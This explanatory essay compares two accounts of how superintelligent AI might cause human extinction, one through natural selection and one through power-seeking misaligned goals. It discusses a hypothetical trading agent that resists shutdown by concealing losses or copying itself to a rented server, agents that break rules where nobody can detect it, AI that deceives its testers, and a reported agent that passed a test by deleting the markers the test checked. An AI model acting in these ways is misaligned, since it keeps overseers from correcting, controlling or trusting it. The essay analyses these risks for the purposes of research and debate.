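# Natural selection and misaligned goals as ways superintelligent AI might cause human extinction

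## What are the two accounts of how AI could end humanity?

There are several arguments that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction if it becomes far more capable than people. In May 2023, hundreds of AI experts and other public figures signed a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat this risk as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not explain how extinction would happen. Philosophers, computer scientists and biologists had already developed two detailed explanations.

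In the selection account, competition will lead companies, governments and perhaps AI systems themselves to copy some AI systems far more than others, and the systems that spread best will tend to be ones that displace people. The power-seeking account holds that an individual AI with goals its makers did not intend will have reason to seek power over people, because power helps with almost any goal.

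### Superintelligence, agents and goals

Both accounts concern superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in almost all domains, including scientific research, strategy and persuasion. A program that can only play chess is not superintelligent, even if it beats every human.

Public models have not reached that level, but their abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation nonprofit METR. METR scores a task's difficulty by how long people take to finish it. In its original measurements, the length of task that leading models could complete doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models do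 worse where success is hard to check. For example, Newsroom America reported that METR's staff found no use for any of the evaluations that AI systems designed for them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities at the AI company Anthropic are advancing at roughly twice their rate of March 2024 to October 2025, probably mostly because AI now does part of the research, according to a summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

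Developers train a large language model, the kind of AI behind current chatbots, in stages. First, an automatic procedure adjusts the model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Developers then give the model tasks, human raters or automatic checks score each attempt, and the procedure shifts the parameters towards whatever earned a high score. This second stage, called reinforcement learning, has driven the recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Developers choose what to score but don't write goals into the parameters by hand, so the model ends up with whatever dispositions scored well.

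A developer turns the model into an agent by placing it inside a program that gives it a task and tools, such as a web browser, a command line or access to a bank account. The model picks an action, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model stops. The same parameters can run in thousands of places at once under different instructions, so adding another copy takes little more than computer time.

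Companies apply the word "agent" to almost any model that acts through software in this way. The arguments about extinction need a stricter definition. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes systems that use models of the world to make and execute plans in pursuit of objectives. A program that follows a fixed script would not meet this definition, even if it sent emails and moved money.

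An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return. Nobody has an inner drive to file one, but most people file because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with things they care about. In this literature, saying that an AI has a goal means that it steers towards some outcome and changes its methods when something blocks the way, whether or not it has feelings.

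A system is misaligned when it has goals its makers did not intend, or behaves in ways that stem from such goals. Misuse is a separate problem that neither account covers. If a criminal asks an AI to write a virus and it complies, the system may be doing exactly what its user wants.

### The two arguments, step by step

The selection account runs as follows.

1. Many variants of AI exist, and people or other AI systems copy some of them far more than others.
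2. Competition, more than concern for safety, decides which variants spread.
3. The variants that spread most behave selfishly.
4. These systems gain control of resources and of their own copying.
5. All humans die.

The power-seeking account has different opening steps.

1. Developers build highly capable systems that plan in pursuit of goals.
2. Some of these systems have goals their makers did not intend.
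3. Those goals give the systems reason to seek power over people.
4. The systems succeed, and people cannot take the power back.
5. All humans die.

In the selection account, behaviour is "selfish" if it spreads a system at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) writes that an AI is often selfish in this sense when it automates a task and leaves a person without a job. Natural selection occurs in any population whose members vary, when differences that pass from one generation to the next affect how many copies or descendants each member leaves. A system's fitness is how well it does by that measure relative to its rivals. An AI's descendant may be an exact copy, a customised version, or a new model that developers train with the old one's methods and data.

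Both accounts depend on the same steps 4 and 5, in which AI systems take control away from people and that control leads to everyone's death. An argument that humans could always switch such systems off would therefore weaken both accounts, as would an argument that machines in control would have no reason to kill anyone. The first three steps differ between the accounts, so an objection to them may affect only one. If researchers showed that training never produces systems with ambitions of their own, the power-seeking account would fail at step 2, but the selection account would survive because selfish behaviour in the technical sense requires no ambitions. Selection would have little effect in a world with one AI developer and no competition, but that developer could still build a misaligned system.

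A trading agent shows the difference. Suppose a software company licenses the agent to two hundred investment firms, and each firm adapts it. Most firms instruct it to obey the law. A few instead tell it "don't get caught breaking the law", a weaker rule that Hendrycks imagines less responsible corporations adopting. Some of the agents under the weaker rule occasionally buy shares just before a client's large order pushes up the price, and regulators miss it. Because these agents' returns look better, other firms switch to the same settings the next quarter, and the software company builds its new version from the records of its most profitable agents. After several rounds, most agents in use break the law when they can get away with it. This behavior spreads without any agent planning to spread or needing to know that other copies exist.

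Suppose instead that a firm has a single trading agent and no significant rivals. The firm wanted an agent that serves its clients, but training produced one whose final goal is to keep making profitable trades. The agent reads in an email that the firm will shut it down on Friday. It can't trade once it is off, so it looks for ways to stay on. It might conceal the loss that prompted the decision, or put a copy of itself on a rented server. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2016), makes the same argument about chess. A machine that wants to play well has a reason to avoid being turned off, because it can't play once it is off.

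The two dangers depend on different conditions and need different remedies. If nobody may copy or imitate a trading agent, the rule-breakers remain a nuisance at a handful of firms, but the agent facing shutdown on Friday has as much reason to resist as before. If the agents cannot plan ahead, the danger of resistance disappears, but a simple program that happens to break rules profitably can still spread from firm to firm. Correcting the goals of the agent that resists shutdown would make it safe, but doing the same for one rule-breaking agent would achieve much less because, as Hendrycks argues, some developers would go on building less scrupulous agents, which would outcompete the scrupulous ones.

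The number of AI systems involved is a less reliable way to tell the two accounts apart. Hendrycks contrasts the selection account with the picture of a single, nearly all-powerful AI escaping from a laboratory, and expects many systems that improve gradually. But the power-seeking account does not depend on that picture either. Carlsmith puts less weight than some earlier writers on a sudden jump in ability or on one actor dominating the world, and considers the combined power that misaligned systems might gain.

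### Disempowerment and extinction

Disempowerment is humanity's lasting loss of control over its future, while extinction is the death of all humans. People could survive disempowerment for a very long time. Tigers and gorillas, for example, have lost control of their future but still exist. Hendrycks points out that their survival now depends entirely on humans, although both are physically stronger than we are.

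Much of the literature argues that AI could disempower humanity but discusses extinction less, so it is easy to mistake a claim about one for a claim about the other. One of Carlsmith's premises is that AI systems permanently disempower more or less all of humanity, and a separate premise is that this would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, so a permanent and comfortable captivity might qualify even if nobody died. Someone's probability of "existential catastrophe from AI" is therefore at most an upper bound on their probability of extinction by the same route.

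Step 5 therefore needs its own support. One possible argument comes from a 2026 press release by Hungary's HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* argues that AI systems and people use the same resources, so a system that copies itself efficiently will eventually divert some that people need to live. Even in that release, Eörs Szathmáry, one of the biologists behind the research, warned that AI might "replace or at least dominate humans", which leaves both outcomes open. Steps 4 and 5 could happen in sequence, if an AI took control and then let people die off, or together, if it killed people to take control.

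### Where the ideas came from

The selection account is the older of the two. The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed the writer Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in June 1863, less than four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. In a mock-solemn tone, Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life and proposed that they were selected for their usefulness to people, much as natural selection acted on plants and animals. People kept and improved the useful machines and let the others die out, as clocks might one day give way to watches. Butler expected machines to become humans' masters in all but name, leaving humans as "the inferior race", in the position of the horse and the dog.

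The letter predicts human disempowerment but expressly rules out extinction, at least for as long as machines need humans to build, feed and repair them. Butler allows that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, and he ends by urging readers to destroy every machine immediately.

Later writers added the idea of runaway intelligence. Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that machines would probably take control at some stage, and mentioned Butler. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described what he called an intelligence explosion. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so each generation could build a more capable one.

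The power-seeking account took its modern form in 2008, when a conference published Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and guard their goals against change, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. In a talk that March, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro warned that even a chess robot, without very careful design, would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself and steal resources. He also briefly discussed selection, observing that competitors in markets and in nature exploit irrational behaviour and so push agents to pursue their goals more rationally.

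Bostrom's 2012 paper set out the account's two standard theses. The first is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. The second, which Bostrom named instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will pursue similar instrumental goals. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to general readers, and Carlsmith's 2021 report restated it as six premises, each with a probability.

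Natural selection became central again in 2023, when Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, applied the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection to AI. In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels asked under what conditions AI systems could undergo Darwinian evolution. In their "breeder" scenario, humans decide which systems reproduce, much as Butler described. In their "ecosystem" scenario, systems copy themselves and compete without human control over the copying. *Evolvable AI* argues that selfish replication in this second scenario reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception, even among very simple systems.

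The philosopher Maarten Boudry replied that AI is still domesticated. He accepted that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be a grave threat but disputed how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that breeding under human control can also go wrong. Breeders can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and limited testing may miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

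## Does natural selection act on AI systems, and would it make them selfish?

In 1970, Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: variation among a population's members, differential fitness (some members survive and reproduce better than others) and heredity (parents who leave many descendants tend to have offspring who do the same). The philosophers Boudry and Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine?* that Lewontin restated the conditions more abstractly in 1985. Neither version mentions genes or living things, so languages and commercial products can meet the conditions, just as animals can.

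### The case that AI development meets the conditions

Hendrycks illustrates selection outside biology with web browsers. Early browsers such as Mosaic displayed only static pages. Later ones added video, tabs and extensions. Users installed the browsers they liked best, and rivals copied the popular features. Internet Explorer had Microsoft's monopoly behind it but became slow and incompatible with many websites. Microsoft issued its final version in 2022. Its replacement, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread to a competitor's product.

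Hendrycks expects AI systems to vary because their users want different things. An army, a bank and a family would each adapt a general model to their own purposes. Groups of differing models also tend to be more accurate than a single model, which gives developers another reason to keep several.

Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, is the easiest condition to meet, since an AI's copies, customised versions and successors all tend to resemble the original. Even one AI imitating another's behaviour is enough.

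As for differential fitness, people use and copy some systems more than others. A system is more likely to spread if it is accurate, cheap or hard to remove, or if it merely appears useful. If a company can switch off one AI with a click but depends on another for its daily operations, the second is more likely to be running a year later, even if nobody planned it.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but many ordinary products in a free market meet them too, and nobody expects car designs to evolve to overthrow drivers. Meeting the conditions is enough for selection to occur, but it doesn't determine how strong the selection is or which traits it favours. Perry Metzger compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* makes a similar objection to his remark, arguing that evolutionary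 questions need quantitative answers. Hendrycks agrees that the strength of selection matters, and holds that anyone who expects it to be weak must argue that AI systems will adapt slowly, that few different ones will exist and that they will compete little.

### What is being copied?

An animal reproduces as a whole and passes on its genes, whereas in AI several things can spread separately. A company that runs a thousand instances of a model copies its parameters, or weights. A rival that reads the company's research paper may copy the architecture or training method without the weights. A customer may copy only the prompt, the written instructions for how a model should behave. Someone who copies a whole agent gets all of these, along with its tools and perhaps its stored memories.

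Researchers already apply evolutionary methods to several of these parts. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, Promptbreeder and EvoPrompt improve prompts through repeated variation and selection, and AutoML-Zero rediscovered core ideas of machine learning by evolving short programs from basic mathematical operations. Müller and colleagues say that even the conditions under which people deploy a system could evolve.

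The researcher Eric Drexler objects that none of this resembles the selection that shaped animals. Every living animal descends from an unbroken line of ancestors that survived long enough to reproduce, so self-preservation underlies all its other traits. *The Resource Frame* (Drexler, 2026) argues that machine learning instead selects parameters, architectures and training procedures for how well they perform a task. When a model performs badly, the training procedure adjusts its parameters and carries on, and nothing in the procedure rewards the model for continuing to exist. It may even be unclear what the surviving entity would be, since many products now combine dozens of models that start up for one task and then stop.

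Boudry uses this point in *What Does AI Want?* to argue that current chatbots do not deceive people in the biological sense. A moth with misleading wing markings depends on fooling predators to survive and pass on its genes. Boudry argues that after a chatbot is released, its success at deceiving people has no effect on whether it is copied in the future.

Drexler's description fits training well, but Boudry overlooks what happens afterwards. Customers choose among finished systems, and developers look at sales and user ratings when they decide what to build next. If users prefer a chatbot that flatters them, its developer has a reason to keep the data and training methods that made it flattering. Drexler worries about this kind of selection. He expects it to favour systems that please people, perhaps with catastrophic effects on human judgement and agency, much as social media companies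 have harmed users by optimising for engagement. He also accepts that AI systems can acquire survival-oriented behaviour in some circumstances, for example by imitating the people in their training data, but denies that current development produces a basic drive to survive by default.

The effect of selection therefore depends on what spreads. In the earlier example of the trading agents, firms copied a line of instructions, which could make law-breaking more common without making any agent more inclined to protect itself. Self-protection would increase if whole agents spread according to how well they withstood attempts to remove them. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, propose that regulators examine the whole system around a model for signs of an evolutionary process. An agent that rewrote its own prompt, launched copies with the new version and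 kept the most successful ones would be evolving even if its weights never changed. The forum post *evolution is dumb and slow right* treats all the code stored in a fully autonomous AI as subject to selection. That is probably true, but selection could still act strongly or weakly on any particular piece of code.

### How Darwinian is AI development?

In a 2009 book, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith compared evolving populations by placing them in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully parents' traits are copied, whether small changes in a trait cause small changes in fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Populations that score well on all of these are paradigm cases of natural selection. Marginal cases include empires, which grow at one another's expense but have no clearly defined births, and most computer viruses,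 which copy themselves without mutating.

Boudry and Friederich place AI near the margins of this space. An AI developer can adopt a rival's invention soon after reading about it, so lines of descent mix, whereas bats could never borrow the wings of birds. Developers also make large changes from one version to the next, while animals mostly evolve through small variations. Boudry and Friederich consider foresight the most important difference. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they decide which results to keep.

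The point about tangled descent is the weakest of these. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* explains that bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by taking genes from quite different lineages, so they don't have to wait for the right mutation. This complicates their family tree and makes them adapt faster. Müller and colleagues suggest that a language model could do something similar by working out which abilities it needs to replicate and then finding code that provides them.

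Large leaps and foresight could speed up evolution too. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compare three ways in which a population might adjust to a new environment. In their mathematical model, each member takes one of two actions, A or B. In each generation the environment rewards the same action for everyone. Members that took it leave *m* offspring each, and the rest leave none. If the environment rewards A with probability *p*, and a fraction *f* of the population takes A, the expected growth rate is

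log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*).

Growth is fastest when *f* equals *p*. A population in which everyone takes A will die out the first time the environment rewards B, so splitting the population between the two actions is better for growth. The gap between actual and maximum growth measures how badly adapted the population is.

Lo and Zhao then suppose that *p* jumps from 0.4 to 0.6, when only one member in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new environment. Under Darwinian evolution, members keep the behaviour they inherit, so the population adapts only as that rare group's descendants outnumber the rest. Under Lamarckian evolution, the badly adapted members also learn during their lives, closing a tenth of the remaining gap in each generation, and their offspring inherit the improvement. Under agent-directed evolution, members also generate new variants of their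 behaviour and keep the one that an outside evaluator rates best.

| Process | Average generations needed to close 90% of the growth gap | To close 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant per generation | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants per generation | 2.0 | 3.9 |

The figures depend on the numbers that Lo and Zhao chose. Most of the Darwinian delay, for instance, occurs because the well-adapted group starts out rare. Lo and Zhao also assume that learning always moves behaviour in the right direction. Even so, their model shows why a process that Godfrey-Smith would call marginally Darwinian need not be slow.

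Boudry and Friederich's claim about the direction of change is better supported. In the agent-directed process, the evaluator largely determines which behaviour the agents develop, and nothing about the process makes that behaviour selfish. But the evaluator can have the wrong target. When Lo and Zhao gave it one, the agents approached the wrong behaviour as quickly as they had approached the right one, and generating more variants brought them there sooner. Natural selection eventually corrected the population, because the group with the right behaviour left more descendants, but the correction could be very slow when the error was small. "Right" here means only the behaviour that grows fastest in the model's environment, which could be good or bad for people.

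Lo and Zhao point to a real case involving the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system whose agents modify their own code. One agent earned a perfect score on a test meant to catch made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

### The argument for selfishness

Hendrycks uses lions to illustrate how selfish behaviour can evolve without selfish intent. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by their rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate sooner. These killings account for an estimated quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made males care for all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself, so the killing can persist without any lion understanding why.

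The corresponding argument about AI is that, as with the trading agents, agents with weaker side-constraints (rules that limit how they may pursue their tasks) have an advantage because they have more options. Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to agents that deceive or manipulate people when doing so helps them succeed.

Extra options are an advantage only if the agent uses them well and the people around it don't punish it. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models this with agents that must sometimes choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct. When the environment rewards only completed tasks, agents that ignore the rule spread fastest, as Hendrycks would predict. If the environment instead rewards the task in 80% of generations and good conduct in the other 20%, an agent that always pursues the task succeeds 80% of the time, but all its copies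 disappear together in the first generation that rewards conduct. Agents do best in the long run if 80% of the copies pursue the task and 20% follow the rule, even though copies then succeed only 68% of the time on average. The fastest-growing population never breaks the rule in situations where people never reward breaking it.

This model makes punishment unusually severe, since one failure leaves an agent with no descendants. In practice, a bank fined for its trading software may well keep using it. More generally, agents with weaker constraints outcompete others only where breaking the rules gives them an advantage. Hendrycks's argument is therefore strongest for violations that are hard to detect, because an agent that breaks the rules only when nobody can tell will look well behaved to anyone deciding whether to copy it. It is much weaker for harms that customers and courts can easily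 see.

The word "selfish" can also mislead. In the biologist Richard Dawkins's metaphor, genes are selfish because the ones that persist are those that get copied. That implies little about whether the animals that carry them are selfish. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder protects relatives that share its genes, so selfish genes can produce self-sacrifice. Boudry and Friederich observe that the genes of cocker spaniels could likewise be described as manipulating people through floppy ears, even though the dogs are friendly.

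The AI Safety Book's chapter *Evolutionary pressures* gives this distinction too little attention. It argues that selection on AI acts at the level of information, which has no equivalent of the altruism organisms show their relatives, so AI behaviour will tend to be selfish. But information could also spread by making an AI honest and useful. Hendrycks discusses the bee in an appendix and acknowledges that selfishness need not involve seeking power or even self-preservation. To support the selection account, however, he needs to show that the systems that spread do so at people's expense.

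Besides job losses, his examples include AI systems that encourage emotional dependence on themselves or help build infrastructure so complicated that only AI can run it. People lose something in each case, though customers may also gain, and none of these harms comes close to extinction. The argument for something worse depends on much more capable systems having no reason to spare people.

### Would AI systems evolve to be altruistic towards people?

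In biology, altruism means helping another organism reproduce in a way that reduces one's own chances of reproducing. It is common in nature. For example, vampire bats regurgitate blood for companions that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives raising the queen's offspring. Hendrycks considers the main explanations for altruism and argues that none of the mechanisms they describe would reliably protect people from advanced AI.

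**Reciprocity.** Direct reciprocity means helping those who are likely to return the favour. Indirect reciprocity means helping others because a good reputation will bring help from third parties. Hendrycks argues that both depend on people having something to offer. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, which can do little for us, and a far more capable AI might see as little benefit in cooperating with humans. AI systems could still exchange favours with one another.

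Reciprocity currently favours people because AI systems depend on them for electricity, chips and repairs. Hendrycks's claim is about a later time when machines can provide these for themselves. Even then, a small return might be enough reason for an AI to help people if doing so took almost none of its resources. Other AI systems might also be wary of one that had betrayed people, although humans seldom distrust each other for killing animals for food.

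In **kin selection**, a gene spreads by causing an animal to help relatives that carry the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton wrote the condition for this as *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness of the two animals, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient raises and *c* is the number the helper gives up. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a gene that made an animal give up one offspring to let its sibling raise three more would spread, because half of three is greater than one.

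Hendrycks states this inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion still follows from the correct version. People and AI systems have no relatedness in this sense, so no benefit to people could outweigh even a small cost to an AI. Copies of the same model are nearly identical, so kin selection could favour help among them. Even if language models have inherited a great deal from humanity by training on human writing, people do not pass on a model's weights to their children, so saving a person's life does not directly create more copies of the disposition to save people. Customers may help a model spread by paying for its help, but that is reciprocity again, and it lasts only while they have something to pay with.

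**Group selection.** Groups whose members cooperate may outcompete groups whose members don't. Hendrycks replies that a group of humans and AI systems would beat a group of AI systems alone only if the humans contributed something. He says adding people to a group of superior machines would be like adding toddlers to a jury. Competition between groups can also make them more hostile to outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, are often generous within their own troop and merciless towards other chimpanzees.

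*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) describes a more hopeful possibility, in which people and AI come to depend on each other and selection begins to act on the two together. Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* compares this to the ancient fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells, and describes the idea as still speculative. It would answer Hendrycks only while AI systems could not easily replace what people contributed. One of the two microbes became the mitochondria that supply our cells with energy. Its descendants are very numerous but can no longer live on their own, so a similar union might save humanity from extinction but not from disempowerment.

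**Moral reasoning.** The philosopher Peter Singer has argued that people have gradually extended moral concern from their own families and tribes to wider groups. Perhaps more intelligent AI systems would extend it further. Hendrycks points out that this would keep humans safe only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems that know them act on them. An AI that set out to maximise the pleasure of all sentient beings might decide that digital minds could produce more pleasure with the space and energy that humans use. AI systems might also know what is right without doing it, as people often do.

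These points show that intelligence does not guarantee kindness, but not that a kind AI is unlikely. Selection would favor unscrupulous AIs only if developers and customers copied them more often than scrupulous ones, which again depends on what those people can observe and what they reward.

Breeders produced gentle dogs by choosing which dogs would have puppies, without relying on any of these mechanisms. Hendrycks doubts that developers under competitive pressure could do the same with AI. He has more hope for good incentives, artificial consciences, and institutions in which cooperators band together against anyone who exploits them, though he thinks each has serious flaws.

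### Parasites and cheats in digital evolution

Biologists and computer scientists have seen exploitation evolve among very simple programs. Müller and colleagues draw on Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than thirty years ago, in which short programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. Ray gave the programs no task, so the ones that left more copies became more common.

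According to The Brighter Side of News, parasitic programs soon evolved that lacked the resource-intensive instructions for copying and used those of neighbouring programs. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and hyperparasites evolved that exploited the parasites. Cooperative programs also emerged, but programs that exploited their cooperation invaded their groups.

In Avida, a later system, each program had its own protected area of memory, and the experimenters rewarded programs for performing logical operations. The protection prevented the simplest kind of theft, but conflict still evolved. When researchers let hosts and parasites evolve together, their conflict repeatedly led to more complex abilities.

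These results differ from another well-known type of surprise in evolutionary computing, in which experimenters set a goal but measure it badly. *The artificial life lesson* describes several involving GenProg, a tool that evolves repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, GenProg had to fix a program that sorted lists. It produced one that always returned an empty list, which passed the test because an empty list is never out of order. In another, the test compared the program's output with a file of correct answers, and GenProg produced a program that deleted the file. Similar things could happen when developers choose AI systems by their test scores. Tierra is closer to a world in which AI systems copy themselves and nobody chooses among them.

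More recent experiments use language models to supply the variation. In Sakana AI's *Digital Red Queen*, a language model writes programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash one another inside a virtual computer. Each round adds a new program, and over many rounds the programs become harder to beat. This suggests that evolution among programs does not have to rely on random changes. However, the experiment is poor evidence that selection creates aggression, because the rules of Core War reward aggression from the start.

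Tierra provides the best support for the claim that exploitation can evolve without intelligence or intent. But its programs ran in an environment built for self-copying, whereas today's AI systems spread mainly because people decide to run and adapt them. Tierra's parasites also exploited programs much like themselves. It takes a further argument to conclude that AI systems would exploit humans, who are very different from them and, for now, more powerful.

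As part of that argument, Müller and colleagues cite the rabies virus, which the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research describes as a very simple organism that has evolved to manipulate its mammalian hosts. Software could also exploit human weaknesses, including the desire for affection and attention. The example makes manipulation more plausible, but rabies has not driven mammals extinct. Boudry adds that parasites almost never eliminate their host populations, that viruses often become less lethal over time, and that evolutionary arms races seldom end in permanent victory for one side.

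Cyanobacteria are a more worrying precedent. These microbes evolved a form of photosynthesis that filled the atmosphere with oxygen and made much of the planet hostile to earlier forms of life. Parasites are under evolutionary pressure to be less destructive because they would die out with their hosts, but cyanobacteria did not need the organisms they poisoned. AI systems would be more like cyanobacteria than parasites if they could run power stations and chip factories without relying on people.

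## Can human choice over which AI systems are copied prevent this?

Companies choose which AI systems to train, copy and sell, whereas nobody chose which programs multiplied in Tierra or which cyanobacteria reproduced. Boudry and Friederich argue that this difference undermines the prediction that selection will make AI selfish, because breeders who control reproduction can favour whatever traits they like.

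### The argument from domestication

Biologists usually call an animal population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By that standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates. Animals that regain control of their breeding have gone feral. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication can leave organisms less able to thrive in the wild, yet populations go feral.

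Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, which a population can meet whether a breeder or the environment does the selecting. He then predicts selfishness, which they think follows only from blind selection, where no intelligent agent decides what reproduces. Hendrycks says in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference greatly affects which traits selection favours.

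Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions as fully as lions do, but when dogs attacked humans, people often killed them or stopped them from breeding, and many breeds became meek and obedient. Owners who wanted fighting dogs used the same process to produce aggressive ones.

People currently select AI systems much as breeders select dogs. GPT-5 followed GPT-4 because people decided what to build, test and release, not because models competed in the wild. They have reasons to drop any system that shows signs of deception or power-seeking.

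Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". An army could breed AI weapons for lethality while keeping full control over which ones it copied. They argue that the dangerous traits would then reflect what the breeders wanted. This matters for the selection account because a breeder who still controls copying can stop. Such breeding could do great harm, but it would not by itself give AI systems control of their own reproduction.

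### Could market competition breed danger that nobody wants?

A dog breeder can usually choose gentle dogs, but competition limits AI companies' choices. If a more reckless system sells better, each company may feel compelled to offer one, even if all of them would prefer that none did. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems that have weaker constraints, are harder to understand and are more autonomous. He sees an early sign of this in the shift from older AI programs, whose rules people could inspect, to neural networks, whose abilities developers struggle to predict.

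Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has accompanied large safety gains in other dangerous technologies. Airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, so they publish their safety records and investigate every accident. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power became one of the safest energy sources by deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents, although critics had predicted that rival operators would sacrifice safety to build cheap reactors quickly.

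Boudry and Friederich attribute the safety of both industries to consumer preferences, strict regulation and liability laws, not to competition alone. They concede that AI may be harder to regulate. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, whereas a general-purpose AI could go wrong in a great many ways. Engineers also understand reactors much better than developers understand neural networks. But Boudry and Friederich argue that neither difference would favour selfishness, because customers, testers and regulators would still select systems deliberately and by many criteria.

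The airline comparison shows that competition does not always erode safety. But airline passengers bear much of the risk of a crash themselves, while a firm that uses a ruthless trading agent may keep the profits and leave the losses to others. Such a firm gives the developer little reason to make the agent less ruthless, so regulators and courts have to do more to make it safe. Airlines also learned from a series of accidents. AI developers could learn in the same way from failures that people survive and can correct, but not from one that ends human control.

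### Could AI systems deceive their breeders?

Unlike a dog, which can't work out why its owner lets it breed, an advanced AI might know that it is an AI, that developers are testing it, and what they hope to find. Researchers call this ability situational awareness. If such an AI already had selfish aims, it could act docile until its release.

Boudry and Friederich accept this, but they suspect the argument is circular, because it is supposed to explain how selfish AI could evolve despite domestication but starts with an AI that is already selfish. For natural selection to be responsible for the selfishness, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever noticing and selecting against the trait. They have seen no compelling reason to expect that.

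The charge is fair about deliberate deception, but the rule-breaking trading agents spread without deceiving anyone on purpose. A harmful trait can build up over generations in the way Boudry and Friederich doubt if it raises measured performance and tests fail to detect it.

Selfish aims might also arise during training, as the power-seeking account holds. People choosing which systems to copy would then start with systems that had a reason to hide their aims. Boudry and Friederich set such cases aside because natural selection would not be the cause, though they admit that this would be little consolation after a catastrophe.

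### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

*Evolvable AI*, published by Müller and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on 20 April 2026, criticises the analogy with domestication as too comforting. Their main objection is that AI developers select for a more dangerous trait than farmers did. Farmers selected animals for traits such as fur colour or the taste of their milk, which don't help an animal escape from a farm. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and humans control other species largely because humans have more of it. Müller and colleagues also suggest that even plant breeding may be less one-sided than it looks, and ask who was controlling whom when people bred cannabis to be more potent.

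They also doubt that any single group decides which AI systems are copied. Some developers publish their models' weights, which hobbyists, competitors and criminals can then copy and modify cheaply. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform may then pick the versions that hold users' attention, and hackers may pick the ones best at breaking into computers. Finally, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria, imperfect restrictions on AI would favour systems that can get round them.

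Boudry first responded in May with *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* in Quillette. PNAS published a condensed version in July, and *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* gives his argument at greater length. As an example of selection for cognitive ability, he cites chess programs, which programmers have selected for playing strength for decades. They now play far better than any grandmaster but are no harder to control. He argues that a desire to dominate would have to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

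Chess is a poor test of the objection because a chess program's only outputs are moves, so playing better gives it no new way to affect the people who run it. An agent that can find security flaws in a client's network might also find them in the software that confines it. Boudry is right that greater ability does not give a system a motive, but it could make control harder to enforce, which would make any unwanted behaviour harder to correct.

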